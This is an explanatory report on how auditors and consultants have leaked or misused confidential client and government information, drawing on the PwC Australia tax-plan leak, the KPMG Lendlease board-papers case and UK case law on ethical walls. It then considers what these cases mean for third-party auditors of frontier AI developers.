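# How auditors and consultants leak confidential client and government information, and what this means for AI auditors

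## What auditors and consultants are trusted with, and how it gets out

Auditors are accountants from outside a company who check its accounts and give investors an opinion on them. Consultants sell advice to companies and governments. Both need information that their clients keep from nearly everyone else. An auditor who doubts that a company will ever collect the revenue it has booked needs the contracts, the customers' payment records and probably the board minutes. A consultant who helps a ministry design a tax needs the draft law before the companies that will pay the tax have seen it. Some people at these firms have passed such information on or used it for their firm's benefit. How they did it matters to clients, and also to the much newer field of AI auditing, where outside auditors would hold similar secrets about AI companies.

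One firm often holds the secrets of companies that compete with each other, partly because there are few large firms to choose from. Four networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), audit most of the world's largest companies and also sell consulting. In 1998, when there were still five, KPMG audited between 20 and 25 per cent of all listed companies in the United Kingdom, according to the House of Lords in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). A firm with that share can hardly avoid having competing clients, such as two supermarkets. Clients also want consultants with experience in their industry. A consultant who has worked for three insurers is worth more to a fourth, partly because of what she saw at the other three.

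### The duty of confidentiality

Accountants' confidentiality rule is subsection 114 of the international code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025). National bodies have matching rules. CPA Australia's *Shades of client confidentiality*, for example, refers members to the same rule under the same number.

The core rule is that an accountant may not disclose confidential information she learns through her work, or use it to benefit herself, her firm or anyone else. She may do either if the client authorises it and no law forbids it. The only other exception is when she has a legal or professional duty or right to disclose the information, as when a court orders her to produce documents, a regulator investigates, or she has to defend herself in a lawsuit.

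The duty of confidentiality covers prospective clients who never signed anything. It continues after the relationship ends, and even after the information becomes public, properly or improperly. It also applies inside the firm, which firms tend to forget, according to *Protecting client confidentiality* (Wales, 2026). Sophie Wales directs regulatory policy at the ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, and she was writing after cases abroad in which firms had used client information for their own benefit. Her test is whether the client would reasonably expect the firm to share or use the information in that way, which rules out doing so to satisfy a colleague's curiosity or in the hope of a sale.

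IESBA says confidentiality serves the public interest because clients talk freely to accountants when they know the accountant will not tell a third party. If that is right, a leak harms more than the client whose secret it was, because other clients may then tell their auditors less.

The code has two weaknesses. First, an accountant who changes jobs or takes on a new client may use "prior experience" but not confidential information, and the two are hard to separate. If she learned at one bank that a certain way of pricing loans loses money, that knowledge could count as either. Second, the code binds only accountants directly. It reaches consultants with no accounting qualification only through the accountants who supervise them, who must take reasonable steps to see that they comply. Otherwise, the client depends on the firm's own policies and the contract.

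Breaches of the duty take two forms, leaks and misuse, which can occur together or separately. A leak occurs when confidential information reaches someone who had no authority to have it, inside or outside the firm that held it. Misuse is using confidential information for a purpose its owner did not agree to, whether or not it leaves the firm. A cleared person, meaning someone with authority to see particular information, can misuse it without leaking it. A hacker who steals a client's file causes a leak even though nobody at the firm has misused anything.

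### Contracts, walls and privilege

What a firm may do with a client's information depends heavily on what the client authorizes in the engagement terms, the contract between them. IESBA lists training, product development, research and benchmarking studies among the purposes for which firms seek permission, and it allows the permission to be general, for example for internal training. When a firm wants permission for a specific use, IESBA suggests telling the client, preferably in writing, which information the firm will use, for what purpose, who will do the work, and whether a reader of the result could identify the client. A firm can also disclose in its standard terms that it serves other companies in the same sector, and treat the client's acceptance as general consent. A client that signs without reading the terms may not know how much it has agreed to, and whether a later use counts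 as misuse can depend on a single clause.

Sometimes the firm does not ask for consent because asking would reveal a secret, such as one client's plan for a hostile takeover of another. IESBA lets the firm go ahead without consent on three conditions: it must not act as an advocate for one client against the other in the same matter, it must have specific measures to keep information from passing between the two teams, and it must be satisfied that a reasonable outsider would probably approve because refusing the work would do disproportionate harm. The firm makes that judgement itself and records its reasons, while the takeover target doesn't know about the measures it is relying on to protect its information.

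The arrangement, called an ethical wall, is a set of rules and access limits meant to stop information passing between teams of one firm that serve different clients. Older judgments call it a Chinese wall. IESBA's examples include separate departments, limits on who can open a client's files, confidentiality agreements that staff sign, and keeping records apart physically and electronically. The Bolkiah case gives a better idea of what such a wall requires in practice.

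Between 1996 and 1998 KPMG worked for Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, mostly on a large lawsuit. Some 168 KPMG people worked for him, and the firm charged about £4.6 million. They learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. KPMG also audited the Brunei Investment Agency, a state fund that he had chaired. In July 1998, less than two months after the firm stopped working for the prince, the agency asked KPMG to trace money that had left the fund. The investigation was likely to lead to him. KPMG decided that he was no longer a client and took the job without telling him.

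KPMG did set up an information barrier. Nobody who held the prince's confidential information could join the new project. The London work was done in a restricted room in a separate building, using separate file servers. KPMG deleted its electronic records of the prince's lawsuit and left the paper ones with its solicitors. The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project, then tried to reach everyone who had worked for the prince. Of those, 146 confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. Another 23 had left the firm, and the solicitors could not trace them. Of the 50 or so people on the new project, 11 had done some work for the prince, though KPMG maintained that none of them knew anything confidential.

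The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, stopped KPMG anyway, even though nobody had shown that anything had leaked. Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, presumed that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm", and required KPMG to prove that there was no real risk. Because so many people were involved and staff rotated in and out of both teams, he thought it very difficult to prevent someone from accidentally disclosing something. He also distrusted a wall set up for a particular job and defended with sworn statements from the firm's own staff. He thought an effective wall had to be an established part of how the firm is organised.

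A smaller case the next year, *Young v Robson Rhodes* (1999, full text on BAILII), had the opposite outcome. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes was helping a group of investors in the Lloyd's insurance market to sue another accounting firm, PKF, over its audits, and then agreed to merge with PKF. Only a handful of people had the confidential information, and the fees had come to about £67,000. The judge let the merger proceed on conditions. Until the lawsuits ended, the three accountants still at the firm who had helped the investors could not work in the same premises as anyone at PKF involved in the audits or the lawsuits, or have any professional contact with them. He did not bar social contact. The documents went to solicitors. Robson Rhodes had to delete its electronic copies, including backups, and the investors could send an independent computer specialist to check, at Robson Rhodes's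 expense if it had not complied. The judge read Lord Millett as leaving one question, "will the barriers work?", regardless of when the firm had set them up.

A wall can satisfy a court. In a dispute that reached the Court of Appeal in 2006, the first judge accepted a law firm's evidence and undertakings and refused to stop it from advising one side in an arbitration, according to the judgment held by The National Archives. But the wall in the Robson Rhodes case surrounded only three people and came with physical separation and an outside check. A firm with thousands of staff doesn't normally work under those conditions. Judges also examined these walls only because the clients were in open conflict and one of them sued. Two supermarkets with the same auditor would rarely have reason to ask a court to examine the wall between them.

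Legal professional privilege is a separate protection that lets clients keep communications with their lawyers from investigators and courts. It does not cover advice from accountants. PwC devised a tax avoidance scheme in 2004 and adapted it for the insurer Prudential. When a tax inspector demanded documents about the scheme, Prudential refused to hand over those that contained PwC's legal advice. The UK Supreme Court, in *R (on the application of Prudential plc and another)* (2013), ruled against Prudential by five to two, although the same advice from a lawyer would have been protected. The majority thought Parliament should decide whether to extend privilege to other professions. An accounting firm that hires lawyers to advise it about its own leak may, as their client, be able to keep that advice from investigators.

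### Four routes out

One way confidential information gets out is that an adviser shares it with colleagues, who use it to win business. For example, an adviser to a transport ministry might tell his colleagues about a planned road toll so that they can sell haulage companies a way to avoid it. PwC's Australian firm did something similar with the government's confidential tax plans. This kind of leak is hard for the client to notice because no document has to leave the firm.

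Secrets also pass from an overseer to the firm it oversees. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors, and KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Similarly, a food inspector who hopes for a job at a restaurant chain might text the manager the date of the next visit. These leaks weaken the inspection, because a firm that knows where the inspector will look can fix problems only there.

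Individuals also disclose information for money or for a cause. For example, a junior auditor might read that a client is about to receive a takeover bid and tell her brother to buy the shares. The firm usually gains nothing from this and may be as surprised as the client. An ethical wall does little to prevent it, because the person who talks is often authorized to see the information.

The last route is theft by outsiders from the firm that holds the secrets. For example, thieves who cannot get into a bank's network might guess the password of the bank's auditor. A firm with hundreds of clients is an attractive target because one break-in may yield the files of many companies. IESBA's duty covers how accountants store, transfer and destroy information, but good intentions do little to stop a capable thief, and the client depends on the firm's computer security being as good as its own.

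This matters for third-party AI auditors, which are outside bodies that use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. Developers here are companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such audits should become normal practice and that published material is not enough, because outsiders cannot tell from it exactly how a company ran a test or whether it softened a bad result. Developers therefore have to show auditors information that their rivals would also like to see. Qualified auditors are scarce, and the paper lists growing their number among the most urgent tasks, so the same auditor may well work for several competing developers. To show that the arrangement is feasible, Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive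 information with financial auditors under controlled terms. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models, and the comparison is natural for them, but it is only as reassuring as financial auditors' record of keeping information confidential. Outsiders also cannot easily check what today's engagement terms allow, since developers mostly give access under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees.

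### What each kind of evidence can show

Inquiries are the best source on how leaks happen. A parliamentary committee or regulator that can demand documents may publish the emails themselves, so readers can trace how confidential information passed from one person to the next. But these bodies step in after something has gone visibly wrong, so their reports don't show how common leaks are, and privilege may keep some of what happened out of them.

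A conviction at a criminal trial deserves more weight because prosecutors had to prove their case against defence lawyers' challenges. But prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove, and the court rules only on those charges, not on whatever else went on at the firm. Settled enforcement cases are weaker evidence than a verdict, because nobody has tested the regulator's account in front of a judge.

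Estimating how often leaks happen requires counts and statistics. Complaint counts include only leaks that someone noticed and complained about. Statistical studies use indirect traces of leaks, such as unusual share trading just before a takeover becomes public. They can reveal a pattern even when no leaker is known, but they seldom identify who leaked, and they work only when a leak affects something that someone is measuring.

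None of these include leaks that nobody detected and that left no such trace. Lord Hope, another of the judges in the Bolkiah case, warned that a client may struggle to prove afterwards how a secret got out or who passed it to whom. In the Robson Rhodes case, the firm's lawyer challenged the investors to describe how a harmful slip might happen, but the judge did not require them to, since no one can tell in advance how mistakes will be made. Leaks are also hard to notice, because the owner of a leaked secret still has it. A company whose plans reached a competitor sees only that the competitor did well that year. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably over-represent people who carelessly left evidence in an email.

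## PwC Australia and the government's tax plans

Peter-John Collins ran international tax at PwC Australia. Between 2013 and 2018 he also advised the Australian Treasury, in confidence, on laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. He passed some of what he learned to colleagues, who used it to sell advice to the companies the laws targeted. The public found out in January 2023.

This leak is unusually well documented because the firm's own emails reached Parliament. The main account is the Australian Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), issued that June. PwC has published its own account, which disagrees with the committee's about how much harm the leak did and how far the blame extends.

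### The consultation and the sales pitch

In 2013 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began a project on how multinationals shift profits to places where they pay little tax. Australia's Treasury invited experts from accounting firms, law firms and the tax departments of large companies to advise it on the project and on Australia's own legislation. People who design tax structures for a living are good at spotting how a draft law will fail, but they also have clients who would like to know what the draft says.

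According to PwC Australia's *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023), four PwC partners, including Collins, signed confidentiality acknowledgements in December 2013, each personally promising not to disclose anything from the consultation without approval. Collins signed again on 15 April 2016 and 19 February 2018. Before signing the first time, he and another partner each forwarded the blank form to Tom Seymour, who led the firm's tax practice. As far as PwC can tell, the partners never alerted its lawyers or risk managers, and nobody set up an ethical wall between their work for the government and their work for clients.

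One result of the consultation was the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law. It targeted companies, many of them in technology, that sold to Australians but booked the sales abroad. The government wanted them to restructure so that they had a taxable business in Australia. Companies that kept avoiding tax risked having to pay it with interest, plus a penalty of up to 100 per cent.

After the government published a draft on 12 May 2015, much of the law was no longer secret. The draft gave a start date of 1 January 2016, but there was speculation that the Treasury would delay it. A company that expected a delay could put off restructuring. If the date was firm, the company needed help soon, and an adviser who knew the date was firm could press the company to sign up before it went to a rival adviser.

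PwC was selling on this basis even before the draft came out. Days before the May budget, Paul McNab, another tax partner, told prospective clients that Collins had been "working behind the scenes with a small group in the Australian Treasury". He also made Collins's confidentiality agreements part of the pitch, saying that they unfortunately prevented Collins from going into detail.

On 5 August Collins confirmed the January start date in an email to two internal distribution lists. The same day McNab wrote to at least one multinational that January remained likely and that the Treasury wanted the law through Parliament by October. A second client received the date. PwC says neither client had any indication that the information was confidential. In September Collins attended a meeting of another government consultation, run by the Board of Taxation, and emailed a colleague the details.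 He wrote that there was no need to share them because it was "all supposed to be secret". In July 2017 he gave a confidential Treasury paper to colleagues and to a client.

McNab reported the results to Seymour in January 2016. He wrote that his team had been aggressive in telling companies to act early, "heavily helped by the accuracy of the intelligence" from Collins. Seymour replied the next day, copied in more colleagues, and praised the "strategic thinking and market hustle". The exchange appears in *PwC* (March 2024), a second Senate report on the case, by the Finance and Public Administration References Committee.

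### What the information was worth

PwC called the sales campaign Project North America. The first stage brought in at least A$2.5 million, according to the Senate committee, which took the figure from the firm's emails. That is very little for a firm with revenue of A$3.4 billion in 2023, as reported in a review that PwC Australia commissioned. The partners presumably hoped for more, since a company that hires a firm to restructure its Australian business may keep using that firm for years.

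The committee also reported, citing the head of the tax office, that the leak put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. The Australian Taxation Office's *Question on notice no. 44* (2023) estimates that the law raised more than A$100 million a year in income tax and about A$80 million in goods and services tax. Those add up to about A$180 million, so the committee's figure may be everything the law raised. It is best read as the tax that would have been lost if every affected company had found a way round the law, not as an actual loss.

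The actual loss was far smaller and may have been nothing. PwC's most contentious scheme, the "foreign partnership" structure, gave a company a small taxable presence in Australia and therefore a small tax bill. Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior tax official, told senators that two or three companies had implemented the structures. PwC's account describes two multinationals that did so and then unwound them after the tax office objected. This contradicts an earlier statement by Hirschhorn, quoted in the same account, that no companies had implemented them. The tax office caught the schemes early enough to protect the revenue, and the Senate committee gave it credit for that.

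PwC also says it found no sign that confidential information was used to design the schemes. It says its partners created them after the government had published the draft law, and that the schemes appear to be based on that draft. If so, the leak helped PwC sell the schemes but not design them. The emails to clients fit this account, since they are more about dates and access than the wording of the law. But the evidence is limited, and PwC's finding no sign of confidential information doesn't prove that none was used.

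Two people told Reuters that PwC had shared information about the law with Google, while Facebook and Uber said in July 2023 that they had received such information, according to International Tax Review's *PwC emails suggest tax leaks extend further than first thought*. A company could receive this information without knowing that it was secret.

### How many people knew

In early 2023 the case looked like the misconduct of one partner. In February Senator Deborah O'Neill put a written question to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses and disciplines tax advisers. In March Seymour, by then the firm's chief executive, called the case a "perception issue". On 2 May Parliament published the Board's answer, with 144 pages of internal PwC emails attached. The names were blacked out, but the emails showed that several partners had known about the plan to use the information to win business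 and had taken part in it. Seymour stood down six days later, after confirming that he had received some of the emails.

The Treasury, whose confidential information had been leaked, had not seen the emails either. It received them that same day, and only because it handles the paperwork for answers to the Senate, according to *Confidentiality* (2023), a Treasury briefing for a parliamentary hearing. The Treasury referred the case to the police on 24 May. Its secretary, Steven Kennedy (2023), in *Referral to the Australian Federal Police of the PwC-Collins matter*, cited the "wide range of individuals" at PwC who had directly or indirectly been privy to the information.

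PwC later gave the Senate committee a list of 63 current and former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing confidential information about the anti-avoidance law. The committee kept the names private at the firm's request. PwC argued that Collins had sent the email to two large groups, that nothing on its face showed a breach of confidence, and that receiving it did not make anyone a participant. This is a fair point, and some of the 63 may never have opened the email. But the list covers only one law and leaves out anyone whom a colleague told in person.

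The emails also went to PwC addresses in Britain, the United States and Asia. PwC International, which coordinates the network from London, hired the law firm Linklaters to investigate what happened to the information overseas. It announced that most recipients had not known the information was confidential and that six people should have asked whether it was. In an explanation that PwC Australia released, it said that international tax specialists regularly received OECD updates, many of them from public consultations, so this one would not have alarmed them. Michael O'Neill, the chief executive of the Tax Practitioners Board, told senators that his agency's understanding was "much broader" than six people.

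Nobody outside PwC can check this, because PwC International has withheld the Linklaters report as privileged legal advice. It refused to give the report to Australian parliamentary committees, even in confidence, or to Britain's audit regulator. PwC Australia's current chief executive, Kevin Burrowes, says he has asked for a copy several times and has never seen one.

### Why it took until 2023

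The tax office issued the first of three public warnings about the schemes on 26 April 2016, less than four months after the law took effect. In August PwC partners confirmed to officials that the foreign partnership structures were theirs, and the next day the officials took their concerns to Seymour. At this point the tax office was investigating aggressive tax advice and had not yet found the leak.

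In September 2016 the Australian Taxation Office began sending the Big Four compulsory notices for documents. PwC received 16 of them by April 2021. It handed over tens of thousands of documents in batches and made tens of thousands of claims, on its clients' behalf, that documents were covered by legal professional privilege. Accountants cannot normally offer clients that protection, but PwC Australia had lawyers among its partners, and its engagement letters said those lawyers directed some of the work. PwC later found that the lawyers had not directed the work on certain engagements. In 2022 a Federal Court judge rejected more than half of the PwC privilege claims he examined in a case about some 15,500 documents.

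By October 2017 the tax office had enough emails to suspect Collins of leaking. It asked the Treasury for his confidentiality agreement and received a blank form. It could not explain the request because tax secrecy law barred it from sharing its findings with the Treasury or even its own minister. In February 2018 Collins signed his third acknowledgement, and the Treasury was still trusting him with confidential information, apparently unaware of the tax office's suspicions.

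The secrecy law did let the tax office talk to the police. After taking legal advice, the office called the Australian Federal Police on 26 March 2018, and it handed over information on 28 June. The police replied the next day that this was not enough to tell whether anyone had committed an offence. The office obtained Collins's signed agreement and passed it on in October, but the police still wanted more documents. The tax office had no power to collect that kind of evidence. The police did not open an investigation, which might have produced it, and they closed their file on 25 March 2019.

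The police, however, regard this episode as a request for advice and say that nobody reported a crime to them until May 2023, according to *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations*, a chapter by a joint committee of the Parliament of Australia. The tax office also asked federal prosecutors whether they could charge PwC over its privilege claims. The prosecutors said no, because they would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the claims were invalid.

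Another 15 months passed before the tax office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board on 2 July 2020. This delay is harder to excuse, because the office's lawyers had named the Board in March 2018 as one of the bodies it could tell. In the meantime, the tax office was reviewing whether PwC had illegally promoted tax schemes. It ended the review in June 2020 without taking action.

The Board began investigating Collins in January 2021 and PwC in March. The tax office then objected that the Board's staff were looking at confidential settlements with taxpayers. The *Australian Financial Review* later reported that the tax office had tried to sideline O'Neill or have him dismissed. O'Neill told senators the article was essentially true, while Hirschhorn called it "fundamentally misleading, at best". Two Board members, former PwC partners who still received income from the firm, attended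 a meeting with the tax office about the case in September 2021 without declaring a conflict of interest.

The Board made its order against PwC in November 2022 and put its findings on a public register just before Christmas. It added the reasons on 19 January 2023 and announced the result on 23 January, the day the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story. By then, more than five years had passed since the tax office first suspected Collins.

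PwC and the Senate committee disagree about how much of the delay PwC caused. The committee accused the firm of using privilege to hide the leak. PwC replies that the emails the Board gave to Parliament were never under a privilege claim, and the tax office's evidence partly supports this. Officials obtained the internal emails by asking for them directly, and had read enough to suspect Collins in 2017. Privilege claims did slow the wider inquiry into PwC's schemes, which could not look at particular clients until some of them withdrew their claims in 2018. After that, the government's own agencies and the rules they worked under caused most of the delay over the leak itself. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that lets the tax office and the Board warn the Treasury about suspected breaches of confidence. As drafted, the law did not cover sharing information with the police, an issue the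 committee considered a key cause of the delay.

### The penalties and the price

The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) cancelled Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, later banned him from financial services for eight years. The Board ordered PwC to train its staff on conflicts of interest, keep a register of confidentiality agreements and report on its progress every six months for two years. The Board did not fine the firm, but the accountants' professional body fined it A$50,000, the maximum at the time.

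The lost business cost PwC far more. On 4 July 2023 the investment company Allegro Funds announced that it would buy PwC's government advisory business, with about 1,750 staff, for A$1. The sale closed on 8 November 2023. The business, now called Scyne Advisory, had brought in a fifth of PwC Australia's revenue, and the firm's revenue fell 26 per cent in the 2024 financial year, according to The Straits Times' *KPMG scandal deepens Big Four accounting firms’ woes in Australia* (2026). The article also covers a later leak at KPMG and a fall in federal contracts for all of the Big Four.

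PwC also stopped bidding for new federal work under an agreement with the government, though people often call this a ban. The pause began in April 2024 and, after two extensions, ran until 14 July 2025. Separately, PwC had promised Scyne not to compete for most government work until November 2028, so most of that work remained off limits after the pause ended. When the Board announced its findings, PwC had 188 federal contracts worth an estimated A$506.7 million. By June 2025 it had three, worth about A$11.6 million, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia*.

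PwC Australia asked Ziggy Switkowski to review its governance and culture, but not how the leak happened. He made 23 recommendations, which PwC published on 27 September 2023 and accepted in full. Staff told him that revenue was "king" and that the firm promoted the people who brought it in. Some partners responsible for managing risk spent up to 60 per cent of their time on work for clients. PwC had no single record of its conflicts of interest, so nobody could have looked up which partners were advising the government on a law and which were selling advice about it.

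The Department of Finance then examined whether PwC was fit to work for the government again. It found that the firm had carried out most of its plan for implementing Switkowski's recommendations, and that the partners involved in the Collins case had left. It chose not to re-examine what those partners had done. The joint committee had wanted the government to bar PwC from new work until the police and the Board finished investigating. The department decided that it did not need to wait because, as far as it knew, the investigations concerned only former partners.

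In June 2025 the Department of Finance understood that the police and the Board were both still investigating. The police inquiry, Operation Alesia, covers events in Australia and overseas. The Board had nine more investigations under way in February 2024, three of them well advanced. It is uncertain what has happened since June 2025, so neither inquiry can be taken to have cleared or condemned anyone.

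### A few partners or the whole firm

For some time, PwC maintained that only Collins had directly broken a confidentiality agreement, but its September 2023 account lists others. Two of the partners who signed in 2013 had forwarded draft OECD reports to colleagues, generally to collect comments for the Treasury. Three more, whom the firm did not name, had shared papers from other consultations, on subjects such as digital currencies and the cash economy. Some of this sharing was probably careless, and its purpose was to help with the consultation, not to win clients. But it still gave confidential papers to people who were not authorized to see them, and it suggests that partners at PwC did not take their promises of confidentiality very seriously.

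The firm also accepted that its leaders had failed. In July 2023 it announced that eight partners had left or were leaving, and Burrowes later said that five of them, including Seymour, were leaving over failures of leadership or governance. But the firm maintained that a limited group was responsible for the leak itself and that it had identified everyone in that group.

PwC's own account makes that hard to accept. In 2017 its lawyers and risk staff found the email in which Collins described a meeting as secret. They questioned him but took no action, because he had signed no confidentiality agreement for that meeting. They did not find the agreements he had signed for the Treasury until 2021. In August 2019 Hirschhorn met Luke Sayers, then PwC's chief executive, and says he suggested that Sayers read the firm's internal emails himself. Sayers says he does not recall this and would have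 ordered a full investigation if the tax office had told him directly about a breach. Yet notes for a PwC governance board meeting mentioned his recent discussion with the tax office and referred to a partner who had sat in on confidential Treasury talks and used the information commercially.

The most damaging evidence comes from 2021. After the Board began investigating, PwC searched its files and commissioned legal advice on the breaches. The advice went to Seymour, who had led the tax practice when the breaches happened and had praised the results. He did not step aside from the matter. PwC did not start an internal investigation until May 2023, more than two years later, and admits it should have done so sooner. It also did not report the breach to the Board, although the Senate committee says the law required it to.

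The committee went further and concluded that PwC had run a deliberate cover-up for years. No court has tested that conclusion, and poor records and managers who preferred not to ask explain some of the delay. PwC International still reached a similar view of the Australian firm's leadership. In a letter of 19 May 2023, which the joint committee obtained and published, it told the firm that leaders had held information that should have made them question their partners' conduct, and that there had been "little to no accountability". PwC International had its own reasons to place the blame in Australia, but it also had better access to the facts than politicians did.

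Although the firm as a whole was blamed, it is unclear who did what. The joint committee doubted that PwC had removed the right people, and feared that some had been "sacrificial offerings" to end the bad publicity. One of the eight partners challenged his removal in court, which found that the firm had not followed the proper process.

### What the emails leave out

Almost everything the public knows about this leak comes from emails that the authorities obtained from PwC and that Parliament published with the names removed. These emails are good evidence of what partners wrote and when, but much weaker evidence of what anyone said. When McNab told a client about the start date, he offered "various other updates we can chat about". The emails do not record what he said in any such chat, or what Collins and his colleagues said to each other in the office.

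The emails do not show what the recipients understood either. A partner who received the date of a new law might have assumed that Collins had permission to share it, or might have known that he did not. Investigators need to question people to find out, and answers given a decade later may be unreliable. The emails also do not show whether a client restructured because of a leaked date or would have done the same after reading the date in the newspaper.

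They also come from one firm. People from other professional firms took part in the same consultation and signed the same kind of acknowledgement. PwC says it does not know what those firms did to prevent similar conduct, and PwC's emails are unlikely to show whether the other firms' partners kept the information confidential.

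## KPMG Australia and its clients' board papers

In 2023 partners at KPMG Australia obtained confidential papers from the board of Lendlease, a property company that KPMG audited, and showed some of them to colleagues who were bidding to audit the bank Westpac. A former KPMG employee complained in May 2024. The firm maintained that his allegations were unsubstantiated, and continued to do so for two months after Senator Deborah O'Neill described them in Parliament on 24 March 2026.

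PwC's partners had passed the government's plans to clients, whereas the Lendlease papers, as far as anyone has shown, never left KPMG. But the people preparing the Westpac bid had no authority to see another client's board papers, so this was still a leak. If someone brought the papers to help with the bid, it was also misuse.

The evidence about KPMG comes mostly from its own statements, its lawyers' reports, and what former partners told the joint parliamentary committee that had earlier examined PwC. Nothing comparable to PwC's internal emails has been made public. No court has tested any of the evidence, and ASIC was still investigating in November 2026.

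### The scorecard

An auditor has good reasons to read a company's board papers, because directors discuss lawsuits, deals and doubtful debts before outsiders hear of them. Those reasons apply only to that company's audit. KPMG partners accessed the Lendlease papers in June and August 2023, according to People Matters' *What the KPMG Australia scandal reveals about leadership culture and corporate accountability*. On 10 October, seven members of KPMG's audit business met to prepare one of their partners, Kim Lawry, for the Westpac bid.

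*How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence* (Santhebennur, 2026) describes one of the documents, a scorecard with Lendlease's numerical ratings of proposals from EY and PwC and comments on the people each firm had put forward and how well they understood Lendlease's business. Lendlease appears to have produced it when choosing its own auditor. At a hearing in August 2026, the committee discussed how the scorecard reached the Westpac team. Paul Rogers, an audit partner, had brought it to a meeting with Lawry on the instructions of Eileen Hoggett, who was KPMG Australia's chief operating officer until June 2026.

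A company choosing an auditor doesn't normally tell one bidder what it thought of the others. A firm that obtains a board's scorecard of its rivals learns which of their people impressed the board and where their proposals lost marks. Few firms can audit a large bank, so KPMG could expect to compete against EY or PwC again. Some of the comments would have been useless in bidding for Westpac's audit, since how well EY understands property development is weak evidence of how well it understands banking. KPMG won the audit, and Lawry became its lead partner.

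Lendlease described what KPMG had told it in a letter of 30 April 2026, quoted in a press article that the blog Media Dragon (2026) reposted. An audit partner had opened two documents from the board papers without authority, and they had been displayed on a screen in front of the Westpac team. KPMG Australia's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services KPMG update* (2026), published two weeks later, describes pages from one client document and one KPMG document. Both accounts could be right, because board papers often include documents written by the company's auditor.

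### What KPMG did with the complaint

The whistleblower was a former director, a rank below partner, in KPMG's audit business. In May 2024 he alleged that partners had used clients' confidential board papers to win audits elsewhere, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *When the watchdog watches itself*. He left the firm shortly afterwards under a separation agreement.

KPMG first investigated the complaint itself. James McClelland, its deputy general counsel, took instructions on the internal investigations from the chief executive, Andrew Yates. McClelland later expressed regret over an internal report of June 2024, in what Accounting Times' *KPMG to identify off the books whistleblowers post hearing* calls "very emotional testimony". The committee wanted to know how many other times Yates had used him to investigate whistleblowers' allegations without scrutiny from the board or the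 senior general counsel.

At a hearing on 19 June 2026, Yates said he had not told the firm's senior leaders sooner because he was reluctant to share the complaint with 680 partners (Malay Mail, 2026). O'Neill replied that a company would have had an executive responsible for such matters. In a partnership, responsibility is shared, which can leave no particular person obliged to deal with the problem.

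In mid-2025 the law firm Ashurst reviewed the internal investigation. It relied on written responses to each allegation by McClelland, the in-house lawyer whose conclusions it was assessing, and did not independently verify them. Ashurst still saw "some risk" that the use of the information did not fall squarely within the engagement terms, according to *KPMG legally advised that ‘no further action was needed’* (Tse, 2026). KPMG later said the external review had supported the internal one.

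Few people outside this circle heard much about it. According to Ethisphere, which advises companies on ethics, KPMG's leaders told their own independent board members that it was a minor human resources issue. Santhebennur (2026), in *KPMG hinted at internal investigation to Westpac in 2025*, reports that in 2025 Yates told Peter Nash, a former Westpac director, that KPMG was investigating a confidential internal matter that referred to Westpac's audit tender.

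The whistleblower kept raising his allegations, writing to board members, to the chair and global counsel of KPMG International, and to ASIC. A board subcommittee that included three independent directors then hired another law firm, Allens, to investigate each allegation about conduct. Allens finished its report in December 2025.

Allens found none of the allegations substantiated. While investigating the allegation that KPMG had wrongly accessed Lendlease documents during the Westpac pitch, however, it identified conduct that had "likely breached" KPMG's confidentiality policy and its terms with its client. Allens concluded that nobody should have shown the scorecard to the Westpac team, but that the scorecard was not particularly sensitive and had given KPMG no competitive advantage.

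The two findings seem to contradict each other, but both may be true if the whistleblower alleged more than Allens thought it could confirm. Accounting Times quotes his claim that papers were "taken and circulated internally within KPMG" and supported bids for major audits. A lawyer could decide that showing pages on a screen, with no benefit to the bid, did not prove that claim. But a director who read only the main finding would have thought the complaint was baseless, even though a partner had shown a client's board papers to people who had no right to see them.

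The lawyers' advice was also unfavourable to the whistleblower. Ashurst saw no proper basis for his claim that a deed he had signed was unenforceable, although it recommended telling him that KPMG was not trying to "silence him". Allens advised that one of his disclosures was probably not protected, because Australia's whistleblower laws cover only disclosures to certain recipients and he had made his to someone else. Malay Mail reports that his computer was repeatedly searched after he complained. KPMG has since apologised to him without reservation.

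### From the Senate speech to the resignations

The day after O'Neill's speech, KPMG told the government that its investigations had found the allegations unsubstantiated and no evidence provided at the time had supported them. *KPMG Whistleblower allegations* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing for a parliamentary hearing, gives the chronology. In its summary to the government, KPMG did not mention that three months earlier its lawyers had found a likely breach of a client's terms. On 1 May it reported two "conduct matters" to the department: the pages on the screen and an inappropriate remark to a team.

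On 14 May KPMG still said publicly that the allegations had "not been substantiated". It presented the two matters as incidental findings of its investigation. In April it had disciplined the people involved, under a process it says began before the speech.

KPMG gave up that position 15 days later, on 29 May, when its *Investigation into whistleblower allegations* (2026) disclosed a third matter, in which staff had improperly shared internal documents containing client information. The firm acknowledged that the whistleblower had raised all three matters, that its first investigation had lacked rigour, and that its leaders had fallen short in acting on the allegations. Yates resigned as chief executive that day. Julian McPherson resigned as head of audit and was to leave the firm after handing over his clients. The chairman, Martin Sheppard, accepted both resignations and later left too.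 In August he conceded to the committee that the process had failed from end to end, according to Accountants Daily's *Resigning KPMG GC appeals to ‘benefit of hindsight’ during interview scrutiny*.

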